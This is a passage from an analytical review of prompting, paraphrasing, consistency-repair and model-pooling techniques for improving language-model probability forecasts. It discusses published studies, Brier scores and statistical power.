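The recursive form is meant to fix this by applying the system to its own output. At depth 2, the two forecasts being averaged have already been repaired once, so the average also includes a forecast for the paraphrase of the paraphrase. At depth 4, the paraphrase version averages the log-odds of forecasts for five wordings, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The user's own wording gets only 1/16 of the weight, so any change in meaning that builds up during rewording can have a large effect.

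Cost also limits the method. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question at depth 1. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this costs $0.02 per question with GPT-4o-mini and that depth 4 would cost about $2,500, so they tried only a few combinations. One used a check based on conditional questions, which requires the chance of an event to equal the average of its chances with and without a second event, weighted by how likely the second event is. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions. Average violation is the mean guaranteed profit over all ten checks.

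| Repair | Depth or rounds | Negation pairs failing | Paraphrase pairs failing | Average violation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43% | 27% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 1 | 33% | 36% | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation | 4 | 9% | 17% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 49% | 22% | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 44% | 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 1 | 30% | 17% | 0.031 | 0.188 |
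| Negation and paraphrase | 4 | 6% | 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Conditional questions | 1 | 51% | 22% | 0.021 | 0.172 |
| Conditional questions | 4 | 53% | 18% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The repairs worked well on the checks they targeted. Four rounds of negation repair cut failures on the negation check from 43% to 9%. But the forecasts became less consistent on other checks. The average violation of the conditional probability check, for example, rose from 0.062 to 0.131.

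Paleka and colleagues reasonably conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy, but whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the repair. Negation repair worsened the Brier score by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the depth. Paraphrase repair improved it by about 0.010, and conditional questions improved it by slightly more. The results have no error margins and come from one fairly weak model, so the ranking of the repairs could change in another test.

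### Why averaging can still worsen the score

The negation result is consistent with the averaging identity because the table compares the repaired forecast with the direct forecast alone, not with the mean score of the two forecasts. If the forecasts from the reversed question are bad enough, the average forecast scores better than that mean but worse than the direct forecast.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how bad the forecasts from the reversed questions would have to be. GPT-4o-mini's average violation on the negation check, measured as guaranteed profit, was 0.036. The squared gap between two forecasts is never larger than this profit, so the mean squared gap was at most 0.036. Plain averaging therefore improved on the mean of the two scores by at most a quarter of that, or 0.009. For the average to score 0.204 when the direct forecasts score 0.185, the forecasts from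 the reversed questions must have scored between 0.223 and 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

This estimate assumes a plain average, whereas ArbitrageForecaster averages log-odds, so overconfident answers to negated questions may explain part of the loss.

If the reversed wording does worse on resolved questions, a user can give it less weight. Its best weight in a weighted arithmetic average is ½ − (Bᵣ − B)/(2D), where B is the Brier score of the direct forecasts, Bᵣ is the Brier score of the forecasts from the reversed questions, and D is the mean squared gap between the two sets of forecasts. When Bᵣ − B is at least as large as D, the best weight is zero or less, and the user should ignore the reversed question. By the estimate above, this was the case for GPT-4o-mini.

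### A test with a 2026 question set

Yuan and colleagues come closest to a replication with a newer model. They used GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that keeps adding questions. The questions were published between May and July 2026, after the model's training data ended, and the search tool returned only earlier articles. Of these questions, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 were about figures in regularly updated datasets, such as economic statistics and share prices. The overall results weight the two groups equally.

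GPT-5.1's two answers were still incoherent. The mean squared gap between their sum and 1 was 0.047, equivalent to a typical gap of 22 points (28 on the market questions and 13 on the dataset questions).

When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question, the measured violations of the sum-to-1 rules fell by 42%. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the random part of a squared error and none of the systematic part, so the drop implies that about 46% of the original total came from random variation. A single pair of answers from a current system is therefore weak evidence of yes-bias.

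With a gap of 22 points, the complement average must score 0.012 better than the mean of the two forecasts' scores. The direct forecasts scored 0.152, and the reversed questions seem to have done worse. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to reconcile related forecasts, which improved the Brier score by 9% on the original questions and 20% on their complements. If both sets had about the same score after reconciliation, the complements must have started at about 0.172. The complement average would then score about 0.150, which is much better than the reversed forecasts but only 0.002 better than asking the user's question directly. Giving the reversed question a weight of 29% instead of 50% would double the improvement over asking directly, to about 0.004.

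Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts, which removed every inconsistency but made the score 4% worse. The improvement from their trained model shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% when it could not read the reasoning behind each forecast. The reversed question thus seems more useful as a source of extra evidence than as a second number to average. However, the improvement required training, which goes beyond prompting and aggregation.

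The direction of the bias can depend on how a user extracts the probability as well as on the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether a label applies to an item and the other asking whether it does not. When the researchers read the probability from the model's preference for "yes" or "no" as its first word, the two probabilities in a pair summed to 74% on average. When the model wrote out a number, they summed to 105%. Both discrepancies were much larger than the variation between repeated runs. These were labelling tasks, not forecasts, but a correction for yes-bias measured with one method could easily shift probabilities in the wrong direction when applied to the other.

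### Paraphrases compared with repeated runs

ArbitrageForecaster's paraphrase repair improved GPT-4o-mini's Brier score by about 5%, but this gain could come entirely from averaging out random variation. *AIA Forecaster* reports that the average of ten runs did substantially better than a single run on 1,610 questions, and Yuan and colleagues gained 6.6% by averaging repeated runs. To know whether the rewording helped, researchers would need to compare it with the same number of runs of the original question.

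In theory, averaging paraphrases should be slightly more accurate than averaging repeated runs of one wording, because the repeated runs all share any error that wording causes, and averaging over paraphrases can reduce it. If the typical forecast varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of w, then using K paraphrases instead of K runs of one wording lowers the expected Brier score by w²(1 − 1/K). With w at 5 percentage points and K at 5, the reduction is 0.002. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the deadline or another resolution criterion could easily raise the score by more than this.

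Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, made the fair comparison, but with factual questions. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and divided a fixed number of answers among different numbers of paraphrases. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning and used this spread to predict whether an answer was wrong. The table shows how often the spread was larger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%.

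| Model and questions | 12 answers to one wording | 2 answers to each of 6 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, asking six paraphrases once each gave 84.9%, better than asking a single wording twelve times. In a separate comparison of ways to vary the prompt, paraphrasing gave the largest improvement without lowering answer accuracy.

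The gains were 3 to 5 points for the two models with post-training and close to zero for Llama 2 Base, the raw text predictor. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models more sensitive to wording, whereas the raw model generalises well from wording to meaning. The second claim is less secure, because the raw model was also sensitive to wording, even though averaging over wordings helped it little. On TriviaQA, with two paraphrases and six answers to each, differences between the paraphrases accounted for 34% of the variance for the raw model and 38% for the chat model, compared with about 17% if wording made no difference.

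The measure that Cox and colleagues call calibration is closer to discrimination, because it depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged. A method could therefore improve it while making the stated probabilities less accurate. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, where the Brier score depends on the probabilities themselves.

Disagreement between paraphrases also means something different for factual questions than for forecasts. A model may name different people as a prime minister's successor when the wording changes, which suggests that it lacks the information. But if an election is a toss-up, the model may give exactly 50% every time. Several wordings can also agree on 80% because the model relies on the same outdated information each time. Agreement between paraphrases shows that a forecast is stable, but it is much weaker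 evidence that the forecast is right.

No published test on resolved questions seems to have compared paraphrases with an equal number of repeated runs in a current model. Such a test would be simple to run, and the outcome data already exist. A useful version would score both ensembles on the same questions and give a margin of error for the difference, as Li and colleagues did when they compared models. If the advantage is around 0.002, detecting it would take roughly 2,000 questions, somewhat more than Yuan and colleagues had.

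## Tests on resolved questions: prompts to consider the opposite or argue against oneself

Reversing or rewording a question gives the user a second forecast to average with the first. The user can also leave the question unchanged and tell the model to look for reasons its answer might be wrong. Psychologists tried this on people long before language models existed, with good results.

### From experiments on people to prompts for models

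In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people general knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their chosen answer was to be right. People were overconfident, but less so when they first listed reasons for and against each answer. In a second experiment, participants chose an answer before writing any reasons. Their confidence became more accurate when they wrote a reason against their answer, but not when they wrote a reason for it. They had probably already searched their memories for support, so asking for more added little.

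In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston had participants judge evidence on topics such as capital punishment. Telling them to consider the opposite, by asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. General appeals to fairness also did poorly with the models that Christian and Mazor tested.

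*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people to make an estimate, consider how it might be wrong, and then make a second one. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people made the second estimate without this prompt. The gain came from combining the estimates, which suggests that a user who challenges a model should average its two forecasts instead of keeping only the second.

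The method may plausibly work on language models because each step of a model's reasoning depends on the text so far. If the first reason favours approval of a merger, the next ones may well do the same, and the final forecast then rests on a one-sided set of reasons. Asking for contrary reasons brings in evidence that the model learned in training but would not otherwise have mentioned.

Prompting a model to consider the opposite could correct biases that averaging over wordings cannot. If a model overestimates the chance of a ceasefire because it mostly recalls hopeful evidence, listing reasons for failure might lower the forecast. The list would not help if the bias arises when the model picks the number, as seemed to happen in the giraffe estimates.

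Prompts can ask for the contrary case in three ways:

| Prompt | Example for the merger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for and against before answering | "List reasons why the regulator might approve or block the merger, then give a probability." | The model may count the reasons instead of weighing them |
| Challenge after a first answer | The model answers 60%, and the user asks "Could you be wrong?" and requests a final number | The challenge hints that the first answer was wrong |
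| Assigned devil's advocate | "Argue that the regulator will block the merger, whatever you believe." The model, or a copy of it, then weighs the argument | A skilled argument for an unlikely outcome may be too persuasive |

When a model is challenged, all three weaknesses can push its forecasts towards 50%, which improves accuracy only if the forecasts were too extreme.

### What "Could you be wrong?" brought out

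In July 2025, Hills asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) three kinds of question and followed each answer with "Could you be wrong?" In the first, the model had to assign each word in a list to either Sara or John. It gave Sara the words about home and family and John the words about careers. When challenged, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes, and it offered to revise the list.

The second question asked which of four people's circumstances would make a disorder of an invented organ, the Glianorex, most common. The model picked one, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was an option. After the challenge, it noted that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Hills got the same response with a disease he had made up, so the model had probably not just memorised the trick question.

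The third question is the closest to forecasting. Hills asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people offered more options often fail to choose or are less satisfied with their choice. The first answer presented the effect as established, although an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. After the short challenge prompt, the model added that the evidence was disputed, which was information it already had.

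Hills repeated each exchange more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. But the test included no forecasts or accuracy scores. All three first answers had a known flaw, so an instruction that makes a model doubt everything would pass. A fair test would also include correct answers and count how often the model abandoned them. In a forecast, the model would have to decide how much each new doubt should change its probability.

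### A test of 38 prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, the most extensive test on resolved questions, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues compared a plain control prompt with 37 alternatives. They used 100 yes/no questions from the ForecastBench set of 8 December 2024, which resolved that month. Some were about events, such as whether four of SpaceX's Starship launches would reach space in 2024. Others were about whether a figure, such as an interest rate or the temperature at a French airport, would rise within a week.

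GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B answered the questions without any news. Their training data ended in July 2024 or earlier. Each model answered each question once per prompt, at temperature zero. The control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format, and the other prompts added to it or modified it.

The researchers preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan in advance so that they could not choose a method after seeing the results. They took each forecast's squared error under the tested prompt and subtracted the squared error under the control prompt for the same model and question. The main analysis was a regression that allowed for differences between questions and between models, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. A simpler analysis, also preregistered, averaged the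 differences and treated them all as independent.

A second study used the same 100 questions to test 18 longer prompts. It added o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. The table shows the prompts most relevant to framing and one-sided reasoning, and those that worsened forecasts the most. Negative numbers are improvements over the control.

| Prompt | Study | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change, simple average |
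|---|---|---|---|
| List pros and cons | 1 | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, then that it has not | 1 | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Imagine different scenarios with and without the event | 1 | −0.007 | −0.012 |
| Yes-versus-no reflection | 2 | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Answer, then look for errors and revise | 1 | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Simulate a debate between two sides | 1 | −0.003 | −0.008 |
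| Simulate a dialogue between a believer in "yes" and a believer in "no" | 1 | +0.009 | +0.004 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 1 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | 1 | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | 1 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the base rate | 1 | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Update a starting probability step by step (Bayesian reasoning) | 1 | +0.030 | +0.025 |
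| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | 1 | +0.033 | +0.028 |
| Restate the question as a statement and give conditional odds | 2 | +0.023 | +0.016 |

In the main analysis, no prompt in either study significantly improved the score, and the last three prompts in the table made it significantly worse. After correction, the simple analysis found significant improvements in the first study for the two base-rate prompts and for one that asked for a general principle first, but it found none in the second study.

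The published p-values make the improvements look weaker than they were. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt has no effect. For the "100 similar cases" prompt, the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of 0.010. The value listed as uncorrected is 0.128, which already includes one correction, and the value listed as corrected is 0.774, which includes two. The main conclusion still holds, because a single correction makes every improvement non-significant.

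The last two columns of the table differ by about 0.005 for every prompt in the first study and by 0.007 or 0.008 in the second. Every comparison within a study uses the same control forecasts, so anything unusual about those forecasts shifts all the estimates together. The ranking of the prompts is therefore more reliable than the claim that any of them beats the control, since the choice of analysis alone can turn a small improvement into a small loss.

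The yes-versus-no prompt makes the model rephrase the question, list reasons for "no" and then for "yes", rate their strength, and give a first probability. The model then checks whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and gives a final one. The prompt combines most of the advice from the human experiments, yet it is estimated to be 0.004 worse than the control in one analysis and 0.004 better in the other.

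Combining prompts did not help either. In the first study, a prompt to imagine the two outcomes and a prompt to imagine different scenarios each improved the score by 0.007 or 0.008. In the second study, a prompt that combined them made the score 0.004 worse. Pratt and colleagues' prompt to consider both sides had also scored worse than their basic prompt.

### Better reasoning or lower numbers

Some of the apparent improvements may come from lower forecasts overall. Among the 37 prompts in the first study, those that produced lower forecasts tended to score better. The correlation between a prompt's average forecast and its change in Brier score, calculated here from the published averages, is about 0.66, and it hardly changes when the two most harmful prompts are left out.

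The control forecasts averaged 45.3%, and the forecasts from the "100 similar cases" prompt averaged 42.7%. If 35% of the events happened (an invented but plausible figure), lowering every control forecast by 2.6 points would improve the score by about 0.005, a third of this prompt's estimated gain.

The pros-and-cons forecasts averaged 44.8%, almost the same as the control. Imagining both outcomes raised the average to 46.9%, and the Brier score still improved slightly. A downward shift cannot explain the results for these prompts, which consider both outcomes, so any real gains probably reflect better discrimination. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues analysed only the overall Brier score, so they could not distinguish a shift from better discrimination.

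The published standard deviations help explain why some prompts made forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt raised the standard deviation of the forecasts from 18.5 to 25.0 points. If forecasts spread out without following the outcomes more closely, the Brier score rises by the increase in variance, which is 0.028 here. The score worsened by 0.025 to 0.030, so the extra spread was mostly noise. A prompt to reason step by step raised the standard deviation to 22.1 points but improved the score by 0.011, which suggests that its more extreme forecasts were often right.

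The prompt that selects one of five proposed answers keeps random error that averaging the five forecasts would partly cancel. Its average loss was also larger than the increase in variance can explain, so discrimination probably got worse.

The conditional-odds prompt may have triggered a yes-bias, because it turns the question into a statement that the event happens and then asks for the odds that the statement is true. Its forecasts averaged 50%, while individual models averaged between 41.5% and 44.8% over all prompts in the second study. Dubois and colleagues found a related effect when they replaced questions with confident statements. But the prompt also asks the model to invent related events and estimate conditional odds, and those steps may have caused some or all of the increase.

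### An automated search scored against the crowd

The prompts in that study came from earlier research and companies' prompt-writing tools. Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, instead used a program to search for good ones. The program started from the prompt Metaculus used for its own forecasting bots and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 25 alternatives. It ran them on 112 questions, then had Gemini modify and combine the five best. After 100 prompts, Wilson tested the top few on another 230 questions. The models received recent news with each question.

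All the questions were still open, so Wilson scored the forecasts against the Metaculus community's forecast. If the community gives an event probability c and the model gives p, the score is

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0. If c were the true chance, the score would be the expected value of a rescaled logarithmic score. The best possible score on the 230 questions was 38.8, which a model would get by copying the community forecast exactly. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

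| Model | Original prompt | Best prompt from the search | Second-best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

Only GPT-4.1-nano improved significantly. Its original forecasts were worse than always answering 50%, and this score penalises confident wrong forecasts heavily, so the new prompt may have helped mostly by preventing extreme answers. GPT-4.1 improved less clearly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worse with both new prompts than with the original. The prompts the search found for GPT-4.1 also improved the scores of GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but worsened those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

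The best prompts for GPT-4.1 made heavy use of red and blue teams, where one side attacks a forecast and the other defends it. This is some evidence that playing devil's advocate helps. But the original prompt already asked for one scenario that leads to "no" and another that leads to "yes", so the comparison is between two ways of considering both outcomes. The new prompts also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested the red-team instruction separately.

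Scoring against the crowd avoids waiting for questions to resolve and removes the effect of luck on outcomes, but it rewards agreement with the crowd instead of accuracy. Suppose the true chance is 60% and the crowd says 40%. A model that correctly answers 60% scores −8.8, while one that copies the crowd scores +2.9. If the crowd overestimates the chance of welcome events, the search will favour prompts that preserve that bias. Wilson acknowledges that the score penalises a model for doing better than the crowd.

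### Does reasoning entrench the first answer?

If models mostly reason in favour of their first answer, a prompt to consider the opposite could correct that bias. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure the bias without knowing the outcomes. A rational forecaster should not be able to predict whether further reasoning will raise or lower its forecast. If a model at 80% could expect further reasoning to raise the number, it should have given a higher number already.

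The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that uses a forecast's starting value to predict how much the forecast will change. A rational forecaster's score is zero. A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Their average score for step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions was 0.037, which means that a forecast starting at 80% moves about 2.2 points further upwards at each step than one starting at 20%.

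They tested six models on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept research papers. One instruction told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be careful about reinforcing its existing beliefs. Another told it to argue only for its existing belief. The table shows average scores on forecasting questions with step-by-step reasoning, calculated here from the published scores for each model.

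| Instruction | All six models | Without Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.067 |

The instruction to consider being wrong seems to reduce entrenchment by about 40%, but nearly all of that reduction comes from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The entrenchment score fell for three models and rose for the other three. Across all tasks, the instruction's effect was small and not statistically significant. He et al. suggest that training has already given models most of the benefit of such an instruction. Alternatively, a general instruction may have little effect, and asking for specific contrary reasons may have more.

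They also had two copies of the same model argue opposite sides, which is close to assigning a devil's advocate. In this setup, none of the 18 combinations of model and instruction showed significant entrenchment on the forecasting questions. Some scores were far from zero in either direction, so the estimates were noisy. Debate also produced smaller changes in belief overall.

The scores may not measure the models' own beliefs. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated a probability after each step, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. A high score could therefore mean that one-sided reasoning shifted GPT-4o's estimates. Random error in the first estimate lowers the score, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to fall afterwards.

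Setups with entrenchment scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. He et al. describe this link as causal, and it remained when they controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt, but no experiment changed entrenchment while holding everything else fixed. The forecasts were also poor. Their fitted line for step-by-step reasoning predicts that even a model with no entrenchment would score only slightly better than always answering 50%.

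The measure could still be useful for checking a challenge prompt before any questions resolve. Suppose "Could you be wrong?" moves 80% forecasts to 70% and 20% forecasts to 30%. The Martingale Score is then −0.33, which is much further from zero than anything He and colleagues found on forecasting questions. If the challenge predictably moves every forecast towards 50%, either the first forecasts were too extreme or the model revises its forecasts too readily when challenged, and telling which requires knowing the outcomes.

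An argument against a forecast also has to address the points that could change it. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that ask a model to list in advance the factual questions on which forecasts of an event will disagree. On 15 Metaculus events, the lists overlapped with the actual disagreements by 40%, compared with 71% when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels. The model that wrote the lists saw only the question, while the forecasters searched the web, which may explain part of the shortfall. The test did not measure whether arguing the opposite case improved a forecast.

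### Could these tests have found a benefit?

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect of realistic size. Suppose every forecast is b too high but otherwise calibrated, and a prompt removes the bias completely. If q is the corrected forecast and o the outcome, the improvement in squared error on one question is

(q + b − o)² − (q − o)² = b² + 2b(q − o)

The average improvement is b², because q − o averages zero. On any single question, however, the second term is usually much larger than the first. With a typical forecast error of 0.45, the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.9b. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the average improvement must be 2.8 times its standard error:

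b² = 2.8 × 0.9b/√n, so n = (2.52/b)²

| Bias removed | Improvement in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,540 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 635 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 282 |
| 25 points | 0.0625 | 102 |

With 100 questions, a test can reliably detect the removal of a bias only if the bias was about 25 points or more, and few models are likely to have one that large. Using four models helps less than it seems to, because they are all scored on the same outcomes. If an unlikely merger goes through, every model that lowered its forecast gets a worse score on that question.

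Real prompts are harder to test than this calculation implies, because they also change forecasts in unpredictable ways. For the pros-and-cons prompt, the differences from the control had a standard deviation of 0.111. Detecting an improvement of 0.0025 would therefore take about 15,500 questions, and an improvement of 0.01 about 970.

Even with the preregistered analysis's more optimistic standard error of about 0.0055 for each prompt, the 95% interval for the pros-and-cons prompt runs from an improvement of 0.020 to a loss of 0.002. Removing a 10-point bias would improve the score by 0.010, which is well inside that range. The interval for yes-versus-no reflection runs from an improvement of 0.007 to a loss of 0.015, so that prompt probably didn't remove a 10-point bias, but it could have removed a 5-point one.

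Correcting for many comparisons makes a benefit even harder to detect. If only one of the 37 prompts worked, it would have to improve the score by about 0.022 to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. The harmful prompts passed because their effects were larger. The study is therefore good evidence that some prompts can make forecasts much worse, but weak evidence against a modest benefit from considering the opposite.

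Researchers testing whether a prompt reduces yes-bias can get more information from each question by asking about both the event and its complement, with and without the prompt. If the prompt lowers both forecasts by b, the term that depends on the outcome is 2b(q − o) for one question and −2b(q − o) for the other. These terms cancel, leaving a total improvement of 2b² for the pair. Running each prompt several times would also reduce random variation. Neither step helps much with desirability bias, which pushes the two forecasts in opposite directions.

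### Leaked answers and lucky prompts

A larger test would still be misleading if the models had access to the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways this can happen, including selecting questions in a way that reveals their outcomes. For example, if a researcher in 2025 uses only resolved questions, the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial to forecast for this kind of reason.

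News searches can also leak answers. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search engines may also rank old articles by what later became important.

A third source of leaks is the model's training data, which may cover events after the model's stated cutoff date. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of one. When the prompt stated a cutoff of November 2023, the model gave the date of their November meeting. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

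Leaked outcomes may not cancel out when the same model answers the same questions under two prompts. If one prompt draws out more of the leaked information, it can appear to improve forecasting when it only improves recall. Leaks can also hide a prompt's benefit, because arguing against an answer the model has already learned can only make the forecast worse. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues left about five months between the latest training cutoff and the outcomes, so leaks are probably a minor problem in their study. Wilson's questions were still open, so they had no outcomes to leak, though the news articles may have mentioned the crowd's forecast.

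Testing many prompts also makes the best one look better than it is. Given the reported standard error, if all 37 prompts had been useless, the best would still have shown an apparent improvement of about 0.012 by chance. The actual best improved by 0.014. The second study combined the best prompts from the first and tested them on the same 100 questions, which should have favoured them again, but the largest gain was only 0.009.

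When test questions are related, a forecaster or prompt is more likely to win by luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster in 2024 who assumes that one candidate will win the American presidential election and bases every other forecast on that assumption. Half the time, this forecaster will beat a more honest one on the whole set. A prompt can benefit in the same way. If share prices rise in the week of the test, a prompt that raises forecasts will do well on every question about whether a share price will go up. *Pitfalls* recommends testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, so that one election or one good week on the stock market affects only part of the result.

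## Tests on resolved questions: combining several models

Averaging in a second model's forecasts can cancel errors that rewording the first model's prompt cannot. The second model learned from different data and had different post-training, so some of its errors should differ from the first model's. Schoenegger and colleagues ran an early test of this on real events between October 2023 and January 2024.

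### Twelve models against a human crowd

Their twelve models ranged from GPT-4 to small open-weight models such as Mistral-7B. The 31 questions covered wars, interest rates, elections and literary prizes. The researchers queried the models within 48 hours of each question opening, so no model could have learned the outcome in training. For each question, they compared the median of all the models' forecasts with the median forecast of people in the Metaculus tournament, which had 925 participants.

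The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human median 0.19, which is not a significant difference. In a further test, the two crowds were equally accurate, but only to within 0.081. That margin is wide enough to include always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. With 31 questions, the study could show that the models' median beat always answering 50%, but not that it came close to the human crowd.

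Three of the twelve models beat the median: GPT-4 (0.15), GPT-4 with web search (0.16) and Google's Bard (0.19). A user would have done better with GPT-4 alone than with the median, but GPT-4 was not an obvious choice, because two of the same researchers had earlier found that it did not significantly beat a forecast of 50% on every question.

Schoenegger and colleagues interpret the gap between their average forecast (57%) and the share of events that happened (45%) as a yes-bias, but the evidence is weaker than their test makes it look. The published test statistic, 86.2, is about what they would get by comparing the average forecast with 0%. Comparing it with 50% gives about 11, and even this result assumes that 1,007 forecasts on 31 questions are independent. Luck in the outcomes matters more, because if the true chances had averaged 57%, 14 or fewer of the 31 events would still have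 happened up to about 12% of the time.

Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that taking the median counteracted the yes-bias. But they report that most of the models shared this bias, which raises the median too. A median only protects against errors made by a minority of the models. If three models out of twelve are far too high, the median barely moves, while the mean rises by a quarter of their average error. The median's good score more likely came from cancelling other errors, and its calibration curve still showed forecasts that were too high.

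### Five forecasts, four pools

Suppose five models put the chance that a merger is approved at 40%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 90%. The table shows the combined forecast from each of four pools, and how it changes if the highest forecast becomes 99% or all five fall by 5 points. The learned pool is a weighted sum with invented weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, though in practice a program would fit them to past questions.

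| Pool | Original forecasts | 90% becomes 99% | All five 5 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.0% | 63.8% | 57.0% |
| Median | 60.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Log-odds pool | 64.6% | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Learned pool | 38.5% | 39.4% | 35.0% |

When the fifth model's forecast changes from 90% to 99%, the median stays the same, the mean rises by 2 points, and the log-odds pool rises by 10. The log-odds pool therefore works best if the fifth model has seen a leaked decision, but the median is least affected by the error if the model has misread an old article.

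The last column shows how each method affects a bias that all the models share. If the original forecasts were all 5 points too high, the mean and median were also 5 points too high, and the log-odds pool was about 6 points too high. The learned pool's weights add up to only 0.7, so it returns a lower forecast than any of the five models, which an ordinary average cannot do. This can correct a shared bias, but it can also lower forecasts that were right.

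### Which pool did best on new questions

Two studies from 2026 compare these methods on events that happened after the models' training data ended. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave fifteen models questions from Manifold, a play-money betting site, without access to news. Douven turned each question into a statement, such as "The US government will shut down on Monday", and asked for the probability that it was true, a format that may encourage yes-bias. The cleanest results come from 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025.

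In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave their models news from saved searches. They used four search services to look up 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market, every two days for two weeks in September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All four models were released before the first search, so none could have learned the outcomes, and using saved results avoids most of the leaks that occur when a researcher searches for old news. The table covers the 144 questions that had settled, using each model's last forecast before the event.

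| | Twelve models, 2023–24 | Fifteen models, no news | Four models with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 31 | 94 | 144 |
| Best single model | 0.15 | above 0.264 | 0.217 |
| Mean | not reported | 0.313 | 0.219 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.343 | 0.215 |
| Best learned pool | not tested | 0.241 | not tested |
| Human forecast | 0.19 | not reported for these questions | 0.176 |
| Always forecasting the share that happened | 0.248 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

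The mean beat the median in one of the 2026 studies and lost to it in the other. In Douven's study, the mean was no more likely to give the higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that did not. Forecasts this poor tend to have smaller errors the closer they are to 50%, which favours the most moderate pool. Among the ten larger models, the mean scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and the log-odds pool 0.360.

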